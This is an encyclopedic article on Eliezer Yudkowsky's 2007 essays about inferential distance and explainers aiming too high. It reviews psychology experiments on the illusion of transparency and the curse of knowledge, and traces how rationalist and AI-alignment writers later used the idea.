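# Yudkowsky's "Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!" and the idea of inferential distance in AI safety communication

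## The October 2007 posts and their argument

Inferential distance is the number of concepts or reasoning steps a listener lacks before a claim can make sense to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, set out the idea in October 2007 in four short blog posts about why explanations fail. He argued that explainers assume far too much shared background. The posts' best-known advice is therefore to aim low, by writing for an audience several levels less expert than the intended one. Yudkowsky had spent years telling people his ideas about AI with little success, and the posts grew out of that failure. People who write about the risks of advanced AI later adopted both the term and the advice.

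The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in November 2006 about the biases that keep people's beliefs from matching reality. A few dozen people wrote for it, but according to its *About* page, most posts came from Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded the community site LessWrong in March 2009. He added his old posts to it, arranged in themed "sequences" that later became a book.

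### A chat about bananas

In the last of the posts, *Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007), Yudkowsky told the story behind them, which begins in December 2002. He had been preaching in a chat channel he frequented that words, like every other useful form of thought, are Bayesian inference in disguise. Bayesian inference means using Bayes's theorem to revise a probability in the light of evidence. One listener did not understand, even though he was an enthusiast who had gone around repeating Yudkowsky's line that Bayes was "the secret of the universe".

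Yudkowsky took the man into a private chat and explained again, without success. He went back a step and explained the prerequisites, but the man did not follow those either. Finally he went back to the theorem itself, and to the question of how seeing that a piece of fruit is yellow should change the probability that it is a banana. The man could not work this out. He kept confusing p(b|y), the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana, with p(y|b), the probability that a banana is yellow. The two can differ greatly. In a bowl of twenty lemons and one ripe banana, p(y|b) is 1 and p(b|y) is 1 in 21.

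From this small confusion, Yudkowsky concluded that explaining anything complicated takes months or years, and that this was why nobody had taken up his ideas about AI. Until that day he had thought universities existed mainly to sell credentials, since anyone could learn from books. He decided he would have to start from the foundation, Bayes's theorem. He could find no decent beginner's introduction to it online, so he wrote *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003), a very long web page under the heading *Bayes' Theorem*.

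It opens with a problem that doctors face. One per cent of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer?

Citing published studies, Yudkowsky reported that only about 15% of doctors answer correctly, and that most say 70% to 80%. The easiest way to the right answer is to count people. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 do not have cancer, but 9.6% of them, or about 950, test positive anyway. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 belong to women with cancer, and 80 divided by 1,030 is about 7.8%. Bayes's theorem does the same sum in one line:

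p(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

A doctor who answers 80% has given the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive, but the question was about the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. When researchers stated the problem in counts of people, 46% of doctors got it right. Wording therefore helps a great deal, but more than half of a highly trained audience still gets the answer wrong. Yudkowsky left the formula until near the end of the page. When he had started with it in the past, people got confused about which symbol went where.

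### Four posts in five days

The earliest of the four, from 20 October 2007, makes a single claim, known as the illusion of transparency. *[SEQ RERUN] Illusion of Transparency*, a later repost for discussion, summarizes it by saying that everyone knows what their own words mean but overestimates how much sense those words make to others. Yudkowsky took the claim from experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar.

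*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) followed within days and added a reason for the illusion. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture the hunter-gatherer bands in which humans evolved, with at most 200 people, no writing, and background knowledge that everybody shared. Somebody who found a new oasis would need to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. The finder was one inferential step away from the rest of the band, where a step is a concept or inference that a person must understand before the next can make sense. Modern science has conclusions that lie a hundred steps from common knowledge, but Yudkowsky argued that people still instinctively expect to be only one step away from their listeners.

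These instincts lead speaker and listener to misjudge each other. In the band, a person who said something with no visible support was a liar or an idiot, and a person who could not see something obvious was an idiot or was being difficult. Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". That argument carries weight with a physicist, who grew up on the history of science from Newton to Einstein, in which simpler explanations kept succeeding. Somebody without that history finds it mildly interesting but not much use for fixing a car or understanding office politics. The listener concludes that the biologist is arrogant for treating the remark as decisive, while the biologist sees the listener shrug it off and concludes that laypeople are hopeless.

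Yudkowsky wrote that when explanations fail, the explainer has usually taken one step back where two or more were needed. A clear argument starts from what the audience already knows or accepts and skips no steps. The explainer should also avoid showing more confidence in an argument than the audience has yet been given reason to share. The explainer should include the needed steps without hinting that the listeners are a dozen steps behind, because they will find that condescending. One commenter suggested a more open approach, in which the explainer admits that the idea sounded crazy to them too at first and warns that it has many unfamiliar parts and will take a while.

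Other commenters defended the listener. One argued that it is sensible to refuse a claim whose support you cannot see, because a person who takes distant claims on trust cannot tell real knowledge from humbug. Another pointed out that errors accumulate along a chain of informal reasoning. If each step has a 95% chance of being sound, there is about a 60% chance that ten steps are all sound, and less than a 1% chance for a hundred. This problem is less serious for established science, where separate evidence supports the intermediate steps, than for a long speculative argument in which each step depends on the one before. Still, it makes a listener's resistance poor evidence of bias, since he may have understood how many steps the argument has.

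*Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, a very short post, appeared on 24 October 2007. A few years earlier, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist known for helping to invent public-key cryptography, had told Yudkowsky about writing an account of his field at a much lower technical level than usual. Merkle had expected it to be useful to academics in other fields, or even to reporters. Instead it became popular among his own colleagues, who cited it more often than anything else he had written. Similarly, Yudkowsky had believed he was writing the *Intuitive Explanation* for elementary school, but his fan mail came from undergraduates taking statistics and from the audience Merkle had aimed for, journalists and professors in other fields.

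Yudkowsky concluded that explainers miss their target "by several major grades of expertise". They greatly overestimate how helpful their words are, but they don't overestimate the audience's intelligence. He blamed self-anchoring as well as the illusion of transparency. People who self-anchor model other minds by starting from their own and adjusting too little. Psychologists study a closely related effect called the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when predicting what others know.

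The page was too difficult for its intended grade-school audience. The opening problem requires readers to take a percentage of a percentage, since the 80% applies only to the 1%, and to understand that a healthy person can test positive. Yudkowsky conceded that he had assumed readers know what a probability is, given no idea more than one example, and set no homework. Later sections use the notation p(A|X), algebra with letters for arbitrary fractions, degrees of freedom, evidence measured in decibels (a logarithmic scale) and Karl Popper's philosophy of science, and include an aside for people who know quantum mechanics. An undergraduate in a statistics course already knows most of this, can skip the rest, and needs to learn only the one thing the page teaches.

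Commenters at the time could hardly believe that this was meant for children. One thought the mammography question was harder than anything on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Yudkowsky replied that he would have managed it at seven, when he learned to solve systems of equations. He had known that other children were worse at math and had allowed for it, but he had "vastly underadjusted", which is a clear example of self-anchoring.

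When MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Explainers Shoot High, Aim Low!*, reposted the essay, a commenter sketched a lesson that aimed lower. A school has five grades of equal size. All the first-graders are boys, all the fifth-graders are girls, and the grades in between are half and half. Somebody draws a name from a hat, and that pupil wins a cookie. The chance that the winner is a fifth-grader is one in five, but it rises to two in five once we learn that the winner is a girl. This example shows a complete Bayesian update without percentages, notation or a medical scenario. Another commenter thought that even this would need pictures and many more examples.

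### How much the two anecdotes prove

The evidence for "several major grades" consists of Merkle's paper and Yudkowsky's mail, and neither can carry much weight.

Citations come from people who write papers, so the citation count in the story shows that specialists liked Merkle's article, but not whether reporters or other outsiders did. Specialists may also cite a readable overview for reasons unrelated to overshooting, such as needing a reference for the first paragraph of an introduction. It is unclear which paper Merkle meant. A commenter who looked for it settled on *Secure communications over insecure channels* (1978), a conversational article with very little mathematics. But by the commenter's own count it was only the eighth most cited of Merkle's works, which does not fit the anecdote. It also presented a new method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line, which alone would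 account for many citations. The commenter assumed that the field was cryptography, but Merkle had also worked on nanotechnology.

Fan mail has a different problem, since readers who gave up rarely write to say so. In the LessWrong post *Trouble with Bayes Theorem?*, one such reader, who had always found maths boring and painful, reports working at the mammography problem and still not understanding it. Yudkowsky also got about as many complaints that the page was too short as that it was too long, which suggests that its readers were at several different levels. The page never read much like an attempt at a grade school explanation, since its opening paragraphs address somebody whose research colleagues are raving about Bayes. Some of the gap between the level Yudkowsky aimed for and the level he reached may therefore come from his vagueness about his aim, which he half admitted when he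 called that aim naive.

The anecdotes suggest that explainers aim too high, but they don't establish by how much. Merkle, by his own account, meant to write for academics in other fields but wrote at a level suited to specialists, a miss of perhaps one level. Yudkowsky meant to write for children but wrote at a level suited to undergraduates, a miss of two or three. Writers who want to correct for the error need to know how large it is in their own case. Hanson made roughly this point in a comment under the post, where he wrote that the best way to match your actual aim to your intended one is to get feedback by finding people at the target level, talking to them and seeing what works, as teachers can.

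Yudkowsky agreed in the comments, and less than a day later he published *Double Illusion of Transparency* to explain why feedback misleads too. The explainer first assumes that the words conveyed the intended meaning. Then the listener repeats them in a slightly different order, and the explainer mistakes the repetition for understanding. Yudkowsky had told people that Bayes's theorem was the secret of the universe, and when they said the same thing back, he thought he had taught them successfully. He knew that students paraphrase their teachers to get good grades, but it had not occurred to him that people would do it when nobody was grading them.

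This is a good warning about one kind of feedback, but it does not really answer Hanson, because feedback also finally exposed the problem in 2002. Agreement and paraphrase had hidden the gap for months, but it became clear at once when the man had to work out for himself the answer to a question about a yellow fruit. The homework problems that readers missed in the *Intuitive Explanation* would have exposed gaps in the same way.

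Yudkowsky's later practice moved in Hanson's direction. A notice on the old page now sends readers to its replacement, a guide in *Bayes' rule* by alexei, Rogstad and Yudkowsky. The guide has readers answer "Which case fits you best?" and offers introductions at different technical levels and speeds. Buttons marked "Say what?" and "Go faster" let readers change level. The writers no longer have to guess one level that suits everybody, although they rely on readers to notice when they are lost.

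### Whether the evolutionary story matters

The hunter-gatherer account is the most memorable part of *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* and the least supported. Yudkowsky cited no anthropology for it. A commenter asked how much of it was guesswork and how much was the consensus view, and gave the example of shamans, who train for years in some isolated societies. The commenter thought some of what shamans learn must take too long to explain to a patient who has to eat an herb.

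Later anthropology gives the objection some support. *The cultural evolution of shamanism* (Singh, 2018) lists restricted entry, usually through a ritual initiation, among the typical features of shamanism. This suggests that some specialists had knowledge the rest of their group lacked and were believed anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone speaking without visible evidence looked like a liar or an idiot. It doesn't refute the claim, because a shaman's secrets might be many separate facts, each a single step from common knowledge, like the location of the oasis. Recent societies are also an imperfect guide to ancient ones.

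The story is even harder to test. Under the same post, one commenter proposed that evolution had made children credulous and adults stubborn. Another offered an equally fluent story for the reverse, in which false beliefs do more harm to children than to adults who have already reproduced. Yudkowsky's evolutionary account could likewise be replaced by one in which people expect short inferential distances because they spend their days among colleagues who share their training. The two explanations make different predictions. A learned habit should weaken more than an inherited one in people who often explain things across fields, but Yudkowsky did not make this comparison.

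Most of the advice does not depend on the evolutionary story. Yudkowsky's advice is to start from what the audience accepts, go back further than feels necessary, write for a less expert reader and check understanding with a problem. This depends on whether explainers overestimate how well they come across, not on why they do, and experiments can settle that. Ordinary experience also supports the warning about condescension. Dropping the story would mean dropping the suggestion that the bias is universal and built in, along with Yudkowsky's diagnosis of the hostile listener as someone acting on instincts that evolved for life in a band of 200. Without that diagnosis, an explainer who meets disbelief has to consider that the listener may have followed every step and found one weak.

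## Experiments on how well explainers judge their audience

The psychology in the 2007 posts comes mostly from Boaz Keysar of the University of Chicago, who tested how well people judge what their words convey. His experiments used single remarks and sentences, which are much shorter and simpler than a lesson on Bayes's theorem.

### Keysar's early experiments

In the restaurant experiment of 1994, people read a story about Mark, who asks his office mate June where to take his parents for dinner. Afterwards he tells her that the place she suggested was "marvelous, just marvelous". Some readers knew that the food had been unimpressive and the service mediocre, and others knew that the dinner had been good. According to Yudkowsky's summary in Read the Sequences' *Illusion of Transparency*, 59% of the readers who knew about the bad meal expected June to hear sarcasm, compared with 3% of those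 who knew about the good one. Both groups should have given the same answer, because June knew only what Mark told her, and he told her the same thing in both stories.

Keysar (1998), in *Language Users as Problem Solvers*, described two variations. In the first, Mark left a written note, so readers could not suppose that his tone revealed his sarcasm, and the result was the same. In the second, the meal was bad but Mark wanted to spare June's feelings, and readers expected June to perceive no more sarcasm than when the meal was good. Keysar concluded that readers worked out what Mark meant, and his words then seemed to them to express it plainly; they had not simply lost track of what June knew about the food.

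Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000) reproduced the effect with Keysar's own stories in *Illusory transparency revisited*, but disputed its meaning. They added versions that left out the private information, and readers of these versions judged the remarks sarcastic just as often as readers who knew that things had gone badly. Private knowledge of a bad meal therefore cannot explain the high figure. Perhaps "marvelous, just marvelous" sounds sarcastic on its own. In a follow-up commentary, *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?* (2000), the critics blamed demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that hint at the expected answer. They also thought that Keysar's speakers behaved too oddly to support general lessons.

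The criticism weakens the 59% figure more than the general idea. If people who know nothing about the meal expect sarcasm, then people who know it was good have let that knowledge change their answer, even though June lacks it. Klin and Weingartner (2009), in *Who Knows What?*, also found the error in three further experiments with written messages, even when the character who read the message was not the one the writer had in mind. But the participants in these experiments are judging characters in a story rather than trying to communicate themselves.

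Keysar's 1995 idiom study with Bridget Bly is closer to an expert's situation. They taught people forgotten English idioms such as "the goose hangs high". Some learned the real meaning, that the future looks promising, and others learned the opposite. Both groups thought the meaning they had learned made more sense, and both expected an uninformed person to guess it. The more they used the idiom, the less sense the other meaning made to them. Technical terms probably work the same way. A statistician who has said "significant" for twenty years may no longer notice that its technical meaning has to be learned.

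Keysar and Henly (2002) tested real speakers and listeners in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*. They recruited 40 pairs, mostly undergraduates, and gave each speaker 16 ambiguous sentences to read aloud, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". The speaker, who knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, had to convey one particular meaning. The listener guessed which, and the speaker estimated whether the guess was right. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but they had succeeded only 61% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two meanings.

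One number from this study often appears the wrong way round. The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, reported that when speakers thought they were understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. Yudkowsky's version is that when listeners misunderstood, speakers thought they had understood in 46% of cases, and that when listeners did understand, speakers doubted it in 12%. Only his version fits the totals:

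0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61% ≈ 72%

So a speaker who felt understood was wrong about a quarter of the time (18 of every 72 cases), rather than nearly half.

Another 37 people listened to recordings of the speakers. They also knew the intended meaning, yet they estimated that listeners had understood only 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. This counts against explaining the speakers' overestimates by knowledge alone, since the overhearers had the same knowledge. Keysar thought the act of speaking caused the difference, because speakers put effort into their pauses and stresses and assume that the effort shows. If the same holds for writing, a colleague who already understands the subject may still judge a draft better than its author can.

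The listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This supports Yudkowsky's double illusion of transparency, in which the explainer mistakes a listener's agreement for understanding.

### Bigger gaps on harder tasks

Keysar's laboratory later found much larger errors. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) sat 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers back to back and gave them 12 phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question, a complaint about lateness, a hint that somebody was planning a surprise or an accusation of infidelity. Afterwards, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings, with the phrases and possible meanings written in English. Speakers expected the Americans to do worse than the Chinese listeners, but still overestimated how well they would do.

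Among the Chinese pairs, speaker and listener both believed in 61% of rounds that the listener had understood, and in about half of those rounds they were both wrong. The procedure allowed no questions or replies, and Lau and colleagues accept that conversation might repair many such errors. *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, an experiment in which pairs took turns giving each other instructions for moving objects on a grid, found that speakers remove some of the ambiguity for their partners. But conversation does not always correct misunderstandings, and Lau and colleagues cite a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not pick up what the departing intern considered the most important information, and both thought the handover had gone well.

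Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, found that partial familiarity with a language made people worse judges of their own understanding. Their 116 Italian listeners heard either Spanish or a Chinese dialect, with a written translation of every sentence, and guessed what the speaker was trying to convey. They guessed more accurately in Spanish, but overestimated their accuracy by 40 percentage points, compared with 28 for the Chinese dialect. In a second study, 296 Mandarin speakers overestimated themselves more for the Chinese dialect than for Spanish. Native Spanish speakers who heard the same Spanish recordings overestimated themselves by 48 points. If this carries over to explanations, readers from a neighbouring field could be the most likely to report, wrongly, that they followed everything.

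The most famous result comes from an unpublished doctoral study by Elizabeth Newton in 1990. One person picked a well-known song from a list of 25 and tapped its rhythm, and another tried to name it. Tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to name about half of the songs. Listeners heard only the taps and named 3 out of 120.

| Who made the estimate | Thought the message was understood | Was understood | Guessing alone |
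|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers, ambiguous sentences (Keysar and Henly) | 72% | 61% | about 50% |
| Chinese speakers, of Chinese listeners (Lau and colleagues) | 70% | 44% | 25% |
| Chinese speakers, of American listeners (Lau and colleagues) | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| Chinese listeners, of themselves (Lau and colleagues) | 85% | 44% | 25% |
| Spanish listeners, of themselves (Ren and colleagues) | 89% | 42% | 25% |
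| Tappers, of listeners (Newton) | about 50% | 2.5% | near 0% |

The gap ranges from 11 points to almost 50, and much of that range may come from how hard the tasks were. People who are unsure how they did tend to give middling estimates, which are too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Ren and colleagues note that their native speakers' overconfidence fits this pattern. It cannot explain why the Italians were more overconfident in Spanish, the easier language for them. Still, an experimenter can get a larger gap by choosing a harder task, so no single figure here gives the size of the illusion.

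### When the explainer knows more

In most of these experiments, the speaker differs from the listener only in knowing the intended meaning, whereas an expert explaining a subject has a whole body of knowledge that the listener lacks. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) came closer to that case and gave the curse of knowledge its name in print. In the study, 51 business students forecast the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from investment reports. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and guessed the first group's average forecast. They earned money for guessing well, which required them to ignore the actual earnings.

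They could not ignore it completely. Camerer and colleagues measured the bias with a weight, w:

guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × uninformed forecast

Suppose the first group forecast $3.00 a share on average and the company earned $4.00. An informed student who guesses that the average forecast was $3.00 has a w of 0, which means no bias, while one who guesses $4.00 has a w of 1 and assumes that everybody knew the actual earnings. A guess of $3.40 gives a w of 0.4 because it lies four tenths of the way from the average forecast to the actual earnings. Two control groups who had not seen the actual earnings guessed the forecasts without systematic error, so the bias came from the extra information.

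Thirteen students who learned the right answer after every guess showed no measurable difference in bias from nineteen who did not. The bias did fall by about half when informed students traded assets that paid out the first group's average forecast. The feedback result is only weak evidence against Hanson's advice to try explanations out on real people, because the students got just one number about each company before moving on to the next, whereas a teacher who watches a pupil get stuck on a particular line learns which line to fix.

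In *The Curse of Expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need for a task, such as learning to use functions of a mobile phone. The most experienced people made the worst predictions. They greatly underestimated the time beginners needed, and techniques meant to correct the bias did little to improve their predictions. People with intermediate experience did better, presumably because they could still remember being slow.

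### From percentage points to grades of expertise

Most of these results agree on the direction of the error. The main exception is Keysar's overhearers, who were not doing the explaining. The experiments offer very little support for Yudkowsky's estimate of the error's size, "several major grades of expertise". An error of eleven percentage points on sentences about guns and bicycles cannot be converted into school grades, and neither can a value of w. Hinds's measurements in minutes come closer, but a person can know that someone is a beginner and still underestimate how long the task will take them.

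Keysar's experiments also tested a different kind of failure from the one inferential distance describes. His listeners knew what a man, a gun and a restaurant were, but they failed because the words could mean two things. Inferential distance is about listeners who would fail even if every sentence were unambiguous, like the man in Yudkowsky's banana story. Keysar's work therefore supports the illusion of transparency, but is much weaker evidence about how many steps an explanation needs. To measure how many grade levels explainers miss by, somebody would have to ask writers which level they were aiming at and then test readers at several levels.

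### Whether simpler writing helps

Even if explainers aim too high, they may gain little from aiming lower. The obvious first step is to cut jargon. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020) gave 650 adults short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, with or without technical terms. Readers found the passages with jargon harder to process and came away less interested in science. Definitions that appeared when the reader pointed at a term did not help, which suggests that adding a glossary doesn't make jargon safe to keep. But the study relied on readers' reports about themselves, and Lau and Ren's findings make it hard to put much trust in a reader's feeling of having understood.

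Laypeople can fail to understand even a summary written for them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes plain-language summaries for the public. *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public improved understanding and accessibility of information* (Santesso and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial across five countries that compared Cochrane's existing format with a redesigned one. With the new format, 53% of readers understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, while 18% did with the old one.

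Language models have made it easy to simplify text, and researchers have begun to measure whether this helps readers understand it. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz and colleagues at Google had a model rewrite 31 difficult texts while losing as little information as possible. More than 4,500 people read either an original or its rewrite and answered multiple-choice questions. The rewrites raised scores by about 4 percentage points on average, and by almost 15 for biomedical research papers, the largest gain. The average gain is modest, given that readers had the simplified text in front of them.

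Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Generated Plain Language Summaries Truly Understandable?*, had 150 people read summaries of medical research written by models or by humans. Readers rated the two kinds about equally, but tests showed that they understood the human-written ones better. Models have improved a lot since then, so that difference may no longer hold. Readers' ratings are probably still a poor measure of how well they understand a text, and this applies just as much when a human writer asks friends whether a draft is clear.

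These studies support writing more simply than experts usually do, which is weaker than Yudkowsky's advice. None of them compared a text pitched one level down with one pitched three levels down.

### Readers who already know the subject

Research on teaching suggests that explaining too much can hurt people who already know the subject, whereas Merkle's story suggests that writing low has no downside, since his colleagues liked the easy article best. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) collected experiments in which guidance that helped novices became useless or harmful as learners gained knowledge. In one line of work, trade apprentices studied electrical wiring diagrams. Beginners did best with explanations written into the diagram, but after more training the same learners did better with the diagram alone. The proposed reason is that working memory is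 small, and a trained learner has to use some of it to read an explanation he doesn't need and check it against what he knows, while a novice needs the explanation to make sense of the diagram.

The effect held up when Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) pooled about 60 experiments in *A cornerstone of adaptivity*. Beginners learned more with more assistance, by about half a standard deviation, and advanced learners learned more with less assistance, by a slightly smaller margin. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) found something similar with ordinary prose. They gave schoolchildren science texts that either spelled out every connection or left gaps. Children who knew little about the topic learned more from the full version. Those who knew more did better on the harder questions after reading the version with gaps, apparently because they had to fill in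 the gaps themselves.

On this evidence, no single level suits a mixed audience, but easy material may hinder experts less outside the classroom. The advanced learners in these experiments were mostly students with some extra training, and they had to work through the material they were given. A professor reading a web page can skip to what is new to them, as Yudkowsky's undergraduates could with the *Intuitive Explanation*. Professors may also want an easy article for reasons other than learning, such as having a clear account to cite or give to students.

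The later guide to Bayes's rule lets readers choose their own level, but they may choose the wrong one. The Spanish listeners who thought they were right 89% of the time were right 42% of the time. Giving readers a short problem at the start would sort them more reliably than asking them to choose.

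## Use in rationalist and alignment research writing, 2007 to 2023

Yudkowsky's largest attempt to follow his own advice was the Sequences, about two years of almost daily blog posts on reasoning, evolution, ethics and other subjects. He started from the basics because he thought nothing he said about AI would make sense otherwise. In a 2011 interview he joked that a project to save the world through AI research cannot compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience already knows some psychology and economics. They would need to know, for example, that people's concern barely grows with the number of lives at stake.

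According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list around 2001 and often complained there that his correspondents could not think in ways he found obvious. When his lessons on Bayes's theorem failed, he went mostly quiet to work on AI himself. He made less progress than he wanted and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He hoped to create a culture that would keep producing researchers while he returned to his own research.

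*Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007) describes how badly Yudkowsky misjudged inferential distance when he tried to write one post about AI goals. People kept telling him about simple utility functions (rules that score outcomes) that they believed would make a superintelligent AI safe, and he planned to explain on about 1 November why this would not work. As an example of people misjudging what a simple goal implies, he chose an old mistake in evolutionary biology. After a few hours of writing, he was still introducing evolution and had not mentioned the mistake. He moved the introduction into a separate post, which then split into several more. He then found that he had never explained why human values are complicated, or how wanting something for itself differs from wanting it as a means.

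By early December he had published about thirty preparatory posts, and he ended this one by postponing the original topic until the next day. He called the episode "a fun little demonstration of underestimated inferential distances". The episode is better evidence than his fan mail because he had set a date beforehand and missed it by a month. But he also blamed the delay on the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long projects take, and he would have written many of the thirty posts eventually.

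Starting so far back made the material hard to navigate. One reader complained that reading the posts in order meant opening a few dozen browser tabs. Volunteers later wrote guides. An index on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, lists the important essays in bold and indents the tangents. It also links to a shorter guide for people with a science background. The index and guides, like the later guide to Bayes's rule, let readers skip what they know.

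Yudkowsky thought the approach had worked. He said in the interview that his research institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. He is not a neutral source, however, and the people who joined were those willing to read hundreds of pages. When the posts came out as a book in 2015, one admirer considered buying copies for other people but decided against it after finding, on rereading, that the preface was written mainly for people who had already read the posts. The admirer thought the book would probably achieve nothing with newcomers and might make a later attempt harder.

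### Bad first explanations

"Idea Inoculation + Inferential Distance", a LessWrong post by Conor Moreton, generalized that last worry. It claimed that people who hear a complicated idea explained hastily or badly remember the bad version, and later mistake a better explanation for the one they have already rejected.

A Mormon who commented under *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* described running into this problem. People who learned of the commenter's religion often asked whether good Mormons get their own planet after they die. The commenter saw at least three huge problems with the question and a tiny seed of truth in it. A proper answer, the commenter explained, would have to start much further back, with the Mormon account of salvation, but by then it sounds like an attempt to convert the listener.

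The word "inoculation" comes from psychology. Compton (2024), reviewing more than sixty years of research, explains that exposure to a weakened challenge makes people more resistant to a stronger one later. The traditional method makes people feel that their view is under threat and gives them a refutation in advance. A muddled explanation of AI risk over dinner often does neither, so the research makes Moreton's claim plausible but does not test it. One commenter pointed out that people tend to warm to things they encounter repeatedly, which would make even a poor first explanation useful. The commenter guessed that the result depends on the listener's initial attitude and on how much attention the idea gets.

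If Moreton is right, aiming too high does more harm than wasting one conversation, and it can be better to say nothing yet. A commenter suggested checking whether everyone has the time and energy for a proper discussion. If they don't, the explainer can postpone it and make clear that this is to give the subject the attention it needs.

Moreton also wrote that people who share a home town, schools, skin colour and family income are probably a short inferential distance apart. Readers disagreed. One felt much closer to people at a coding course in San Francisco than to childhood friends, and another thought that having taken an economics class mattered more. An explainer who judges distance by social background could easily explain at the wrong level.

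### Distance as an explanation of disagreement

People soon used the term to explain disagreement as well as failures to understand. LessWrong's reference page, *Inferential Distance*, keeps to the original sense of missing steps or concepts. But when LessWrong users discussed in 2010 how to calculate inferential distance, one of them took it to mean a difference in how plausible a conclusion seems. In that sense, someone could understand a claim perfectly and still be far from the person making it, because they think the claim is almost certainly wrong. Inferential distance then just means disagreement, so it can't explain why people disagree.

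In 2015 a LessWrong reading group revisited the original posts. One member concluded that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or even sounds ridiculous, the listener should suspect inferential distance, because that is much more likely than a real flaw.

This is reasonable advice for a student of chemistry. Thousands of people have checked the textbook, so an apparent gap usually lies in the student's knowledge. The advice is much weaker where experts contradict each other, as they do in alignment research, because they can't all be right. It also works only if the listener can tell who the experts are. The commenter who defended listeners in 2007 argued that trusting distant claims leaves people open to humbug, but added that people accept such claims all the time. Both scientists and people selling nonsense have had some success in persuading the public.

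Giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt can also hide a failure to understand. Another commenter under the 2007 post described a bad biochemistry lecture about predicting what a protein does from its similarity to other proteins. The idea seemed logical, so the commenter worked out a way to do it and fitted everything the lecturer said into that scheme. Asking about specifics at the end revealed that the commenter had understood only the words "homology" and "prediction". A listener who suspects inferential distance would do better to ask for the missing step. An expert who knows the step can usually supply it, and if it doesn't exist, the listener has found a real gap in the argument.

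### How far to trust a long argument

The other objection made under the 2007 post was that errors build up along an informal chain of reasoning. Listeners who have followed every step therefore still have a reason to doubt the conclusion. If the errors are independent, twelve steps that are each 95% likely to be sound have a 54% chance of all being sound.

The commenter who raised this went further and claimed that even dramatically more reliable steps would not allow dramatically longer arguments, so that only formal methods could support a long chain. The arithmetic is kinder than that. If p is the chance that a step is sound, the number of steps that brings the whole chain down to even odds is

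n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Chance that each step is sound | Chance that twelve steps are all sound | Steps before the chain falls to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | about 7 |
| 95% | 54% | about 14 |
| 99% | 89% | about 69 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long, so checking each step is well worth the effort. Getting to 99% is difficult. As the same commenter noted, informal arguments often depend on being unable to imagine an alternative and include unstated assumptions that all have to be true.

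The multiplication also misleads when the steps are not independent. Suppose the first step has a 90% chance of being sound and, if it is, each of the other eleven has a 99% chance. The whole chain then has an 81% chance of being sound, but someone who judged each step separately might give each one 90% and multiply to get 28%. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 54% chance of being sound, give a 79% chance that at least one is sound. Even if a step in a chain fails, the conclusion may be true for some other reason.

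Inferential distance also differs from the length of an argument. Some of the steps a listener lacks are concepts, such as conditional probability, and learning a concept adds no new way for the conclusion to be wrong. A listener may need twelve lessons to follow an argument with only two doubtful premises. So a writer who wants to persuade a sceptic has to do more than start from what the sceptic already knows. It also helps to say which steps are definitions or well-established results and which are guesses.

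### The call for distillers

In 2007 one commenter proposed that if you can't explain your research to a layman, given enough time, you don't understand it yourself. Another replied that an experienced teacher is probably better than a distinguished mathematician at explaining arithmetic to eight-year-olds. The teacher's advantage is knowing more about eight-year-olds. If explaining is a separate skill, a field could have specialists in explaining.

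In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for specialists in distillation, which in alignment research means rewriting existing results so that more people can understand them. Wentworth thought many technical researchers in the field were bad to mediocre at explaining their work, and that even the better ones needed a lot of time for it. He gave the example of his own result about abstraction, which took him two months to publish after he had worked out the rough mathematics because it took so long to explain. He didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still had not written a decent account of why the result was interesting.

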